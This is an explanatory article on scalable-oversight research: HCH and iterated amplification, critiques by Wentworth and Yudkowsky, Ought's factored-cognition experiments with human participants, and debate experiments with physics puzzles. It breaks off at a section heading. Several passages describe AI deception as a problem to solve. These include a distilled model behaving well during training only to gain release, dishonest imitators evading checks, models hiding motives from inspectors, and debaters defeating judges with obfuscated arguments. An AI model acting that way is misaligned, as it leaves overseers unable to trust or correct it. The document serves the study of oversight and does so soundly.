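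Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that imitation can remove only a person's unsystematic errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, calls systematic human error a weak point that both the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic have identified in debate. He models debate as a tree with human judgments at its leaves and suggests changes that would partly reduce the problem. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked how to set the error rate that the model assumes. The usefulness of any guarantee based on the model depends on that rate, which no theorem provides.

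### Wentworth's case against general factorization

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people cannot divide problems generally enough for methods like HCH to solve alignment. He accepts that some problems divide well, and cites assembly lines and competitive markets as successful examples. His case against relying on division has roughly four premises:

1. A hard problem leads to many subproblems, which people must divide in turn, and a single one that they cannot divide may ruin the answer.
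2. The helpers in HCH imitate people, so human organizations provide evidence about how well they would work together.
3. Human organizations coordinate badly, and the problem gets worse as they grow.
4. Much of this would remain true if everyone in the organization meant well.

The first premise resembles the error calculation. If even a small share of subproblems resist division, a large tree will almost certainly contain some. But the premise is too strong as a general rule, because H can sometimes drop a subproblem and approach the question another way. How much the premise matters depends on how often another approach exists, which probably varies by task.

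Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the second premise. He imagines helpers that do a task at roughly human level but lack a human employee's other wants, and he expects identical copies to engage in less office politics. Wentworth replied that the original appeal of HCH was the safety that comes from imitating people. A designer who relies on that safety must also accept that the copies may share people's tendency to hide evidence against their own answers.

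On the third premise, Shah pointed out that a hundred rounds with two subquestions each approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies unavailable to any human bureaucracy. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that coordination that worsens with size would start to improve at extreme sizes. Shah agreed that scale is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before.

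Much of the discussion concerned the fourth premise. Wei Dai argued that economists trace most inefficiency in organizations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still struggle to find out what each action costs and who contributed what. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who generally shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described housemates who trusted one another completely but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by charging one another a fixed price for each unit of infection risk.

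Dai replied that inefficiency need not be a problem for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour. A firm that needed a thousand employees to do the work of two would go bankrupt, but an amplified system can waste most of its calls and still give X a better answer to learn from. This reply works well against complaints about inefficiency but is weaker against false messages that spread because they are persuasive. Wentworth imagines a helper deep in the tree who ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know some claim. The more compelling the message, the more people pass it upwards, and a larger tree generates more such messages to choose from.

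Shah's most successful reply was that copies of a model can share protocols. Training a thousand employees in an elaborate way of working costs far more than training one, but a designer can develop a protocol once and use it in every copy. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH depends on such protocols, proposals should make them central and researchers should test them on people now. Both also thought that a small team of their own copies would do better than a single copy.

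Wentworth largely grants the small improvement that a single round of amplification needs, so there is less disagreement about that step than the argument first suggests. He doubts that the improvements continue as the tree grows, and examples from human firms cannot settle that question because firms have neither identical staff nor free labour. He and Shah also disagreed about how much the relay experiment, in which people passed a task along a chain, should count against the method, since Shah said he had predicted its outcome.

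### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a 2018 critique that a tree of helpers could solve hard problems and still pursue something that none of its members wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the critique with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The system can converse in Chinese, but the person inside does not understand the conversation, so they cannot express their own taste when the system orders from a restaurant menu. Similarly, kind and honest people could operate the parts of a Turing machine without making its program kind or honest, because they would not know what the program was doing.

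Hubinger's later proofs use this arrangement. Each H carries out one step of a program without needing to know the program's purpose, and that program could be a dangerous AI system. The strategy that makes HCH powerful in theory therefore gives no reason to think HCH is safe. Safety would require the people in the tree to divide problems in ways they understand, and the complexity results do not show how much HCH could do under that restriction.

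Yudkowsky imagines helpers who each know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then disappear. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires advanced calculus, without running an intelligent program they don't understand. He sees no way for their good intentions to control how an idea is used if none of them understands it.

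Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. He argued that systems become misaligned because of particular optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the most approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He also conceded that aligned agents could together carry out unaligned optimization, and said the disagreement was about whether people can decompose cognitive work. He proposed looking for simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results and running the experiment.

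His reply states what a safe amplification step would have to achieve, but gives no general way to tell whether a particular step achieves it. Yudkowsky shows that nothing guarantees safety automatically, but some divisions could still be safe. Neither argument establishes how many useful tasks can be divided safely.

### Inexact imitation

Yudkowsky found it especially promising that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, with no hidden behavior added. Training on results gives no such guarantee, because a test can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's cube without revealing that it also uses the computer's memory chips to transmit phone signals.

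He doubted that anyone could achieve exact imitation safely. Imitating a person exactly requires all of that person's abilities and often more, just as a human would need pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator. A model that could do this would already be powerful, and developers would have to trust it before they had used amplification to make anything trustworthy. The safety of an imperfect imitation depends on how it differs from the person. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that was only good enough to fool human judges could contain any harmful behaviour that humans cannot detect.

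Rare deviations can matter in a large tree. In one of Yudkowsky's calculations, the tree sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker could usefully replace a billion of them. A dishonest imitator replaces each of these with a probability of one in a million, so about a thousand replacements get through. Comparing such an imitator's work with a real person's gives very little evidence each time, and Yudkowsky estimates that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is dishonest would take about seven million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a better test would need only a fixed number of comparisons per dishonest imitator. However, he had become pessimistic about this particular scheme, which trains a large set of imitators and checks them against one another.

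Christiano wanted an imperfect copy to be less competent without becoming harmful, so that his approach would not rely on perfect imitation. He named two further requirements. The first, which he calls informed oversight, is for an overseer more capable than the model to examine its reasoning for hidden side effects. The second is to use other techniques to look for situations in which the model might behave disastrously. He told Yudkowsky that a proof that either requirement was impossible to meet would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

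### Reliability, security and universality

Christiano had already divided part of the problem into two tasks. One of them, reliability amplification, combines several copies of a policy that fails with small probability into a policy that fails less often. Majority voting is the simplest example. Distillation can introduce new errors, so amplification has to remove at least as many in each round, or the model will become less reliable over time.

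Security amplification deals with inputs that cause failure every time, such as a message that would persuade any copy of H to do something harmful. Voting does not help because all the copies fail together. The aim is to take a policy for which such inputs are already hard to find and make them much harder to find. One approach is to divide the input so that each copy reads only short messages, which leave little room for manipulation. But this also prevents each copy from understanding the whole, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

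Universality is a more ambitious condition on the overseer. An overseer "epistemically dominates" a computation if it already knows everything the computation could be said to know, so that learning the computation's beliefs would give the overseer no reason to change its own. If HCH dominated every computation it had to supervise, no program inside the tree could deceive HCH by using knowledge that HCH lacked. Christiano later cited his work on universality and on the two kinds of amplification as his most relevant writing on the spread of persuasive messages and on harmful goals that arise within the tree.

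It is uncertain whether HCH can meet this condition with an acceptable amount of computation. Christiano assumes that if HCH can simulate a computation with a budget of N, it can dominate that computation with a budget of kN, for a fairly small k. Critics tested this assumption on an imagined theorem prover that reasons like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often reached correct results without explaining how. HCH might have to work out why the program succeeds before it could match its knowledge, and the computation this requires could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the program. Universality would answer much of Yudkowsky's objection, but it assumes that people can break down even unfamiliar and intuitive reasoning into steps they understand.

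### When the distilled model has other aims

Even a perfectly safe HCH would not guarantee a safe X, because a model could reproduce the amplified system's answers for the wrong reasons. For example, it might pursue an unrelated goal and give good answers during training only to increase its chances of release. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that truly pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces such a model.

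Hubinger proposes adding intermittent oversight to iterated amplification. Each time the training target changes, a person assisted by copies of the current model inspects that model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. The inspectors use tools that reveal its internal workings and search for inputs on which it misbehaves. If they find a problem, the developers can correct it or abandon the approach before deployment.

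This arrangement makes the overseer at least as strong as every target the model has learned to imitate. The model could still become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks it must find one for the method to run on a practical amount of compute. Even a model weaker than the overseer might evade it, since hiding a motive may be easier than finding one. Inspection therefore has to begin before the model becomes deceptive.

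Detecting deception directly may be too hard, so Hubinger suggests checking a simpler property that rules it out. A "myopic" model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and disregards the later consequences. It would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain influence later. The proposal still requires tools that can check whether a model is myopic, and training may not produce models transparent enough for those tools to work.

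Theory from 2025 has narrowed the claim about inner alignment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that a correct training signal and continued training during use are enough only in low-stakes contexts, where developers can observe mistakes and train them away before the harm adds up. Continued training offers little protection against a model that behaves well until a single action can cause irreversible harm. The sketch also assumes good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, a problem that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) attributes to dishonest debaters who split easy questions into intractable ones. UK AISI describes all current debate protocols as insufficient in some way.

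## Experiments in which people saw only part of a problem

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not settle by argument whether people can divide hard thinking into parts, and Christiano proposed experiments. In 2018 no language model could do the helpers' work, so Ought used people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Ought's project as earlier work of this kind and argues that social scientists and machine learning researchers should collaborate, particularly on tasks that current machine learning cannot do.

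By the middle of 2018, Ought had tried the idea only informally, with one person dividing a question and answering all the parts. That person still remembered why they had asked each subquestion. Ought therefore planned sessions with about five people to see how much harder the work becomes when whoever answers a subquestion doesn't know why it was asked.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber led a relay experiment for Ought from September to November 2018, following an idea from Shlegeris, one of the three researchers behind the algorithmic puzzles. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing a short program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

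The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes that player left, and someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when a player's program produced the right answer, which the website can check automatically.

The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per problem, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the organizers expected a relay to be substantially slower, so many problems probably had too few players to test the method fairly.

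The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Their program kept a record of which digits a number already contained. One line wrongly marked the first digit as missing, and it was still there when the last player finished. Each player had only ten minutes, which was too little time to understand so much code and also look for a mistake in it. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

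Other chains went better. Three players solved a problem about prize strings by building quickly on one another's work. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing his whole turn to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a definite task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. He could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The task is self-contained in the sense of the factored cognition hypothesis, but an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that a fast test would help.

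Ought found that players needed several attempts before they learned to prioritize helping the next person over making progress themselves. Useful habits included restating the problem more simply, writing tests for finished parts and keeping a task list that showed which tasks were ready to start.

The organizers drew no firm conclusion from the four successes. They had not compared the relay with people working alone under controlled conditions, and their players had little practice at it. Skill also varied so much that some players could not have solved the problems even without interruptions, so it was hard to attribute any particular failure to the division of the work. Ought started running smaller, more stable teams in response, but later decided not to continue the project.

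Wentworth and Shah disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment, and a relay differs from HCH in ways that matter to their disagreement. Each relay player inherits all the earlier work, so the amount to read grows with the length of the chain. In a tree like HCH, each person reads one question and a few short replies, however many people work below them. A tree also allows several people to answer the same subquestion so that their answers can be compared, whereas a relay has only one copy of the program, and a bug in it affects everyone who follows. However, relay players could see the original problem and inspect the faulty line, while someone in a tree who receives a wrong number from below can't see the work that produced it.

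### Reading comprehension in Mosaic

Ought built a web app, Mosaic, for experiments with trees of questions. A participant opens a workspace that shows one question, writes subquestions, and later uses the replies to write an answer. Other people answer the subquestions in separate workspaces, without seeing the rest of the tree. Ought had planned to have a human manager assign the work, but this proved harder than expected, so it used a scheduling program instead. The program ensured that no two people worked on the same question and that subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

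In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour factored generation experiments, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most of the experiments, each person had 90 seconds per workspace.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was nevertheless confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. The 90-second limit forced them to divide the work but also made them frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, such as to 400 characters per workspace, without a time limit.

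To save labour, Ought introduced oracles, participants with full background information and unlimited time. Oracles directly answered the subquestions that everyone already expected people to be able to break down, and the other participants worked on those where this was in doubt. An oracle plays roughly the same role as the partly trained model X in iterated amplification, because it answers a question without anyone having to build the tree of subquestions beneath it.

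Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached its hardest part. Stuhlmüller later explained that the early experiments were meant to improve the setup, which changed a lot from week to week, rather than to collect data on the hypothesis. The figures above are therefore better evidence of the resources such experiments require than of what a practised group could achieve.

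### Why Ought moved to judging answers

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would choose between two proposed lists, and could ask subquestions to help decide.

Ought gave four reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, nobody needs to reproduce their ability by dividing the task, as long as someone can judge the results. Judging is also often easier than producing. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving one. Christiano had doubted that this is true of arguments, and the Sudoku example does not resolve his doubt, because a person judging an argument has to work out what to check, which the rules of Sudoku already specify.

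A more practical reason was that any interesting task required an extremely large tree under factored generation. Ought could get around this by letting oracles answer for whole branches, so that participants worked through only the most difficult ones. Someone then has to choose those branches, and the most informative are those most likely to expose a failure. If Ought let an adversary choose them, and the adversary won by finding a case where dividing the question does not work, the setup would already be close to factored evaluation.

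The last reason concerned training. Factored generation produces examples of good behaviour, which are enough for a model that can imitate them exactly. If a model cannot, the examples do not show which of its deviations are serious. Judgments about which of two answers is better do show this, so they can serve as a reward. Stuhlmüller described the switch as a move from amplification with imitation learning to amplification with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by maximizing a reward. The 2018 puzzle experiments had used only imitation.

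### The music-review game

Ought's first design for factored evaluation was a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. It proceeds as follows.

1. A judge receives the question of what the reviewer thinks of the album. The judge may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so can never read the whole review.
2. Two experts who can read all of it each propose an answer. One is honest. The other is malicious and tries to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted.
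3. The judge may put up to six questions to the experts before choosing between the answers.
4. The experts may again give competing replies to each of these questions. A different judge, who sees only that question and its two replies, decides which one to accept and can ask further questions in the same way.
5. At the bottom of the tree, a judge chooses without asking anything. The accepted reply then goes back up to the judge who asked for it.

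The experts can mislead a judge in many ways, but they cannot invent a quotation or misstate where it occurs in the text. If a malicious expert claims that the reviewer hated the album, the judge can ask for the passage that best supports the claim, and the passage the judge gets will be in the review. But it may be sarcastic, or the next sentence may contradict it.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019), a talk by Stuhlmüller, illustrates the same scheme with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. A judge who has never heard of the plan has to decide whether it could have worked, and two experts give opposite answers. The judge asks for the best argument that it could have worked, then asks how strong that argument is. A new judge receives only the question about the argument's strength,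 with two competing answers, and may divide it again. Eventually the choice depends on a piece of text short enough for a judge to read.

The reading limit was meant to imitate a situation in which the experts know more than the person who rewards them. In training, a language model could generate the two answers, and the judge's choice would supply the reward. People still played all the parts in these experiments because Ought considered machine learning too weak for open-ended reasoning. Ought also ran small projects with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to see how soon models might help. By autumn 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments.

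### Two months without an answer

The trees grew large despite the hope that factored evaluation would keep them small. In what Ought called an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without deciding the original question.

Such a tree can be shallow. If the first judge asks six questions and each of the six judges below also asks six, two levels already contain 6 + 36 = 42 questions. A third full level would add 216. Each question in the actual tree needed more than four assignments on average, partly because a judge has to return after the replies arrive.

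Ought responded with a variant called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path through the tree to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. In a game with five levels and six questions per judge, this reduces the fifth level from as many as 7,776 questions to one. The method depends on the honest expert recognizing which branch contains the decisive error, because the malicious expert's answers on the other branches stand.

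Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants played repeatedly and received feedback. Some interesting tactics did appear, but most of them suited the rules of this particular game or the style of Pitchfork reviews, and Ought wanted methods that would also work on other questions. Four of the strategies it collected were more general:

- In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into distinct claims and asks the experts for evidence on each, with arguments about whose evidence is better.
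- In Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, the judge asks the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one and which parts are likely to mislead, then asks for the evidence that would help most.
- Christiano and William Saunders proposed always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide between the answers, and then carrying out that procedure.
- Saunders and Mati Roy proposed similar schemes in which the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard form, so that the judges only have to check it.

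Ought considered none of them sufficient. They differ in how much the judge has to do. In Claim Validation, the judge has to break down an answer about a text they haven't read, while Christiano and Saunders let the experts propose the method. Their approach shifts the difficulty to judging which method is sound, because the malicious expert will propose one too.

Participants also made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading a question, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

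In its October 2019 update, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reading questions. It had also concluded that devising strategies required a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, to focus on the problem for a long time. From then on, its own staff would design the strategies and test them in small stages, starting with single-layer trees.

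### Arguments about film reviews

Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and others at Ought ran the next experiment, which Ought published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. It replaced the game's back-and-forth with a complete argument that an expert wrote in advance. The participants only judged the argument's steps, much as in the schemes by Saunders and Roy.

The expert read a randomly chosen review from film critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported this root claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

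Ought prepared every argument in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw the root claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Other judges each saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Nobody was supposed to see more than one step of the same argument.

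At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared a percentile of their estimates with a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, which would fail a threshold of 50%. The method accepted a root claim only if every step in its argument passed.

There were 51 reviews with one argument each, and 49 of these had enough judgments for the main analysis. At depth 2 they contained 207 steps, or just over four per argument. The participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

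### Accuracy at three depths

Without any evidence, participants could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to guess, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The table shows the results for each depth, using the percentile and threshold that Ought chose to accept the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

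| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

About half the claims were false, so a method that rejected everything would score 51%. Ought picked the settings after seeing the data, which can inflate the scores. Judges at depth 0 had no basis for a decision, so their 55% gives an idea of the size of this effect. The improvements at depths 1 and 2 are larger and came mostly from accepting true claims.

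There is little sign that the second level helped. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1, and Ought said its results do not show whether the two depths differ significantly. The judges of root claims at depth 2 could also read more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims plus 200 of rebuttal, compared with 200 of each kind of quotation at depth 1, though some of the extra text was standard wording. The comparison between the two depths is the most important one for factored cognition because depth 1 is just one person looking at a few quotations, so any benefit of dividing an argument among several people would have to appear as a difference between them.

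The clearest evidence in favour of judging arguments step by step comes from their weakest steps. Ought found that the arguments for nine of the 25 false claims had at least one step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with only one of the 24 true claims. So in roughly a third of the false cases, people who saw only a fragment of the argument found a step they considered very weak.

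### Disagreement between judges

Different judges often gave widely different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. The average estimate was over 50% for most steps, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. The judges all agreed that some true claims were obviously true, but never that a false one was obviously false.

On many false steps most judges were wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. The best setting at depth 2 instead used the first percentile of the judgments on each step. With only a handful of judgments per step, that is close to the lowest one, so a single judge could usually reject a claim by putting one of its steps below 23%. This rule gets stricter as more judges rate each step, and Ought had not kept the number of judges per step constant.

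Other settings gave worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59%, and 40% of the accepted claims were false. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%, and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims. Because the results depended so much on these settings, Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

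Larger trees would probably reject more true claims if their steps were no easier to judge. At the best setting, 10 of 24 true claims passed at depth 2. If steps fail independently, each step of a true argument passed about 81% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5, which would have about 150 steps if they branched at the same rate. Under the same rule, each step would have to pass 99.5% of the time for even half of the true claims to get through. Ought wanted larger trees because they could make individual steps easier to judge, but the improvement would have to be very large.

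### How the judgments went wrong

Ought examined the errors made when using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It counted nine false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed, one more error than the reported accuracy implies. For eight of the nine false claims, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence.

One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Both sound relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing. Ought proposed letting experts rebut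 with claims, which could have their own evidence. This failure therefore has more to do with the format than with dividing the argument.

Other errors are harder to blame on the format. One claim stated that a film was about high-school activists, and its evidence was that the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review makes clear that they are immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. Ought described the pattern with probabilities, where S is a false claim, q is a short quotation and t is the whole text:

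P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quotation q is right to find the claim S plausible. Sometimes a slightly longer quotation would correct that impression. In other cases, the relevant remarks are spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal.

True claims failed for a related reason. In one review, the critic describes a decent woman named Ruth who deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck that spews smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole shows that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence does. Indirect or ambiguous evidence like this contributed to six of the 12 rejections of true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight, and some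 rejections involved both.

A larger tree could in principle divide Ruth's paragraph into separate observations and then ask what they suggest together. But someone would have to notice that this question was worth asking. In this experiment, an expert who had read the whole review chose the subquestions, so the judges never had to. The film-review study therefore tested whether people can check a division that a well-informed person has prepared. It did not test whether they can find a useful division without an overview, which is the harder task that judges faced in the music-review game.

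### Reading the results with the limits in mind

Evans (2020) announced the film-review study on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the study's results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments and what this implied for alignment methods that rely on factored cognition. Nobody replied in the thread. In Ought's list of its work on factored cognition, the next item after the January 2020 report is a September 2022 primer on language models. By then, Ought had moved on from experiments with people alone.

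The failures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the success rates suggest. Most relay players had only a few turns, participants in the music-review game had to invent strategies as they played, and Ought revised the judges' instructions in the film-review study while collecting data. Iterated amplification would use a person, or a model of one, with a settled way of dividing questions, and none of these experiments tested the kind of protocol Shah expected copies of a model to share.

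The trees were also far too small to show how larger ones would behave. The earlier example of ten subquestions and six rounds involves 111,111 people. At 90 seconds each, a single tree of that size would take about 2,800 hours, which is more than four months of work for all of Ought's participants at a combined 150 hours a week. Training avoids this work by using X, but experiments with people have no X unless an oracle takes its place.

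The successful experiments also had limits. In the film-review study, Ought's employees wrote the claims knowing the purpose of the experiment, and they were told to choose claims that suited arguments of depth 2. There were too few participants to prevent some from judging more than one step of the same argument, though Ought asked them whether this had influenced them and excluded the judgments of those who said it had. In the music-review game, one expert was always honest, whereas two samples from a language model may both be wrong.

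The reading limit also made the difference between judge and expert unusually mild. Any participant could have understood a Pitchfork review in a few minutes if the rules had allowed it. A judge supervising a model on unfamiliar physics lacks the concepts as well as the text, and may not understand the decisive passage even after finding it. Verified quotations gave the judges facts they could be sure of at the bottom of every tree, as the primitive questions did in the algorithmic puzzles. Ought planned to give the experts access to whole books, then to anything they could find with Google, and finally to rely on expertise that no judge could acquire in a reasonable time. It also wanted to move from questions with right answers to questions about what people should do. The published human experiments stopped before any of these stages.

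Designs of this size are best suited to testing a single step. The depth-2 judges who had to assume that all the subclaims were true did what H does in one round of amplification when X's answers are correct, and they sometimes accepted a root claim that did not follow. If most people make this mistake, adding votes or levels would not correct it. But an experimenter can find it with one question and a few judges, then change the instructions or the form of the argument and try again.

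## Debate experiments and arguments whose error cannot be found

Ought's trees grew quickly because each question led to several more, and someone had to answer all of them. Debate follows a single branch. Two models disagree about an answer, each supports its side with a few claims, and they choose one disputed claim. The next round concerns only that claim, and the rounds continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. In the earlier example of a six-level tree, a debate covers only six of the 111,111 questions.

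*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

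This works only if the right answer can be supported by a tree of arguments, however large, in which a person can understand each step. In their December 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano identify this assumption with the factored cognition hypothesis and describe it as roughly equivalent to saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. The honest debater must also know which branch contains the mistake.

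### Physics puzzles and changing rules

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the right answer honestly, the other defended a wrong one, and a judge who did not know the subject chose between them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Like Ought, the team had also tried questions about texts that the judge could not read in full, but it preferred physics because the judges lacked the concepts as well as the information.

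The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-text debates did not work reliably even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument.

The team therefore introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters make two to four claims within 250 characters and then object to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

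Narrowing the dispute created a new difficulty, because a claim separated from the rest of the argument loses some of its meaning. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" meant only the ice if the opponent disputed the increase, but the ice and the air together if the opponent disputed the spilling. Barnes and colleagues expect this kind of ambiguity wherever people break a hard question into small pieces, so the finding also applies to trees without debaters.

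They addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now being challenged, so it cannot choose the more convenient definition. If it answers inconsistently, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. Since nobody can copy a person, the human debaters agreed to replay earlier rounds when an answer had shifted.

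By the end of 2020 the rules had changed several times:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evades questions | Each round concerns one disputed claim |
| Claims are true but misleading together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Words change their meaning between rounds | Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next branch costs part of the debater's score |
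| A bold probability beats an honest one | The score measures how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last change deals with a case in which something is 98% likely, the honest debater says so, and the other debater claims 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer to what happened, the debater who exaggerated wins 98% of the time.

### A hundred steps, one of them false

None of these changes solved a problem Barnes had encountered while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

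A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They call these "obfuscated arguments". Each reaches a false conclusion through many plausible steps, and neither side can locate the error.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is false. Nobody can tell which, so each step looks 99% credible. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false for some other reason, as Barnes did with perpetual motion, but has to pick a step to dispute and has only a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a true step and the dishonest side wins. Checking ten steps at random would find the error 10% of the time, and a 90% chance would require checking 90.

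The judge cannot believe a debater just for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument with 100 true steps. Whether the long argument is flawed or honest, the step the judge examines almost always turns out to be correct. Accepting both kinds of argument would reward dishonesty, and rejecting both would mean that long honest arguments never win.

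Multiplying the probabilities does not help either. If errors in the steps were independent, 100 steps that are each 99% likely would all be true 37% of the time. In the example, there is always exactly one false step, so the chance that all the steps are true is zero. If the steps were all true 99% of the time and all false otherwise, that chance would be 99%. Each step is 99% likely in all three cases, so estimating the steps separately cannot distinguish an argument that is certain to contain an error from one that is 99% likely to have none.

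In practice, honest arguments resembled the dishonest ones. Two honest arguments about the physics questions each contained around 30 claims, even though less than half of the tree was written out. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

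### Constructing an obfuscated argument

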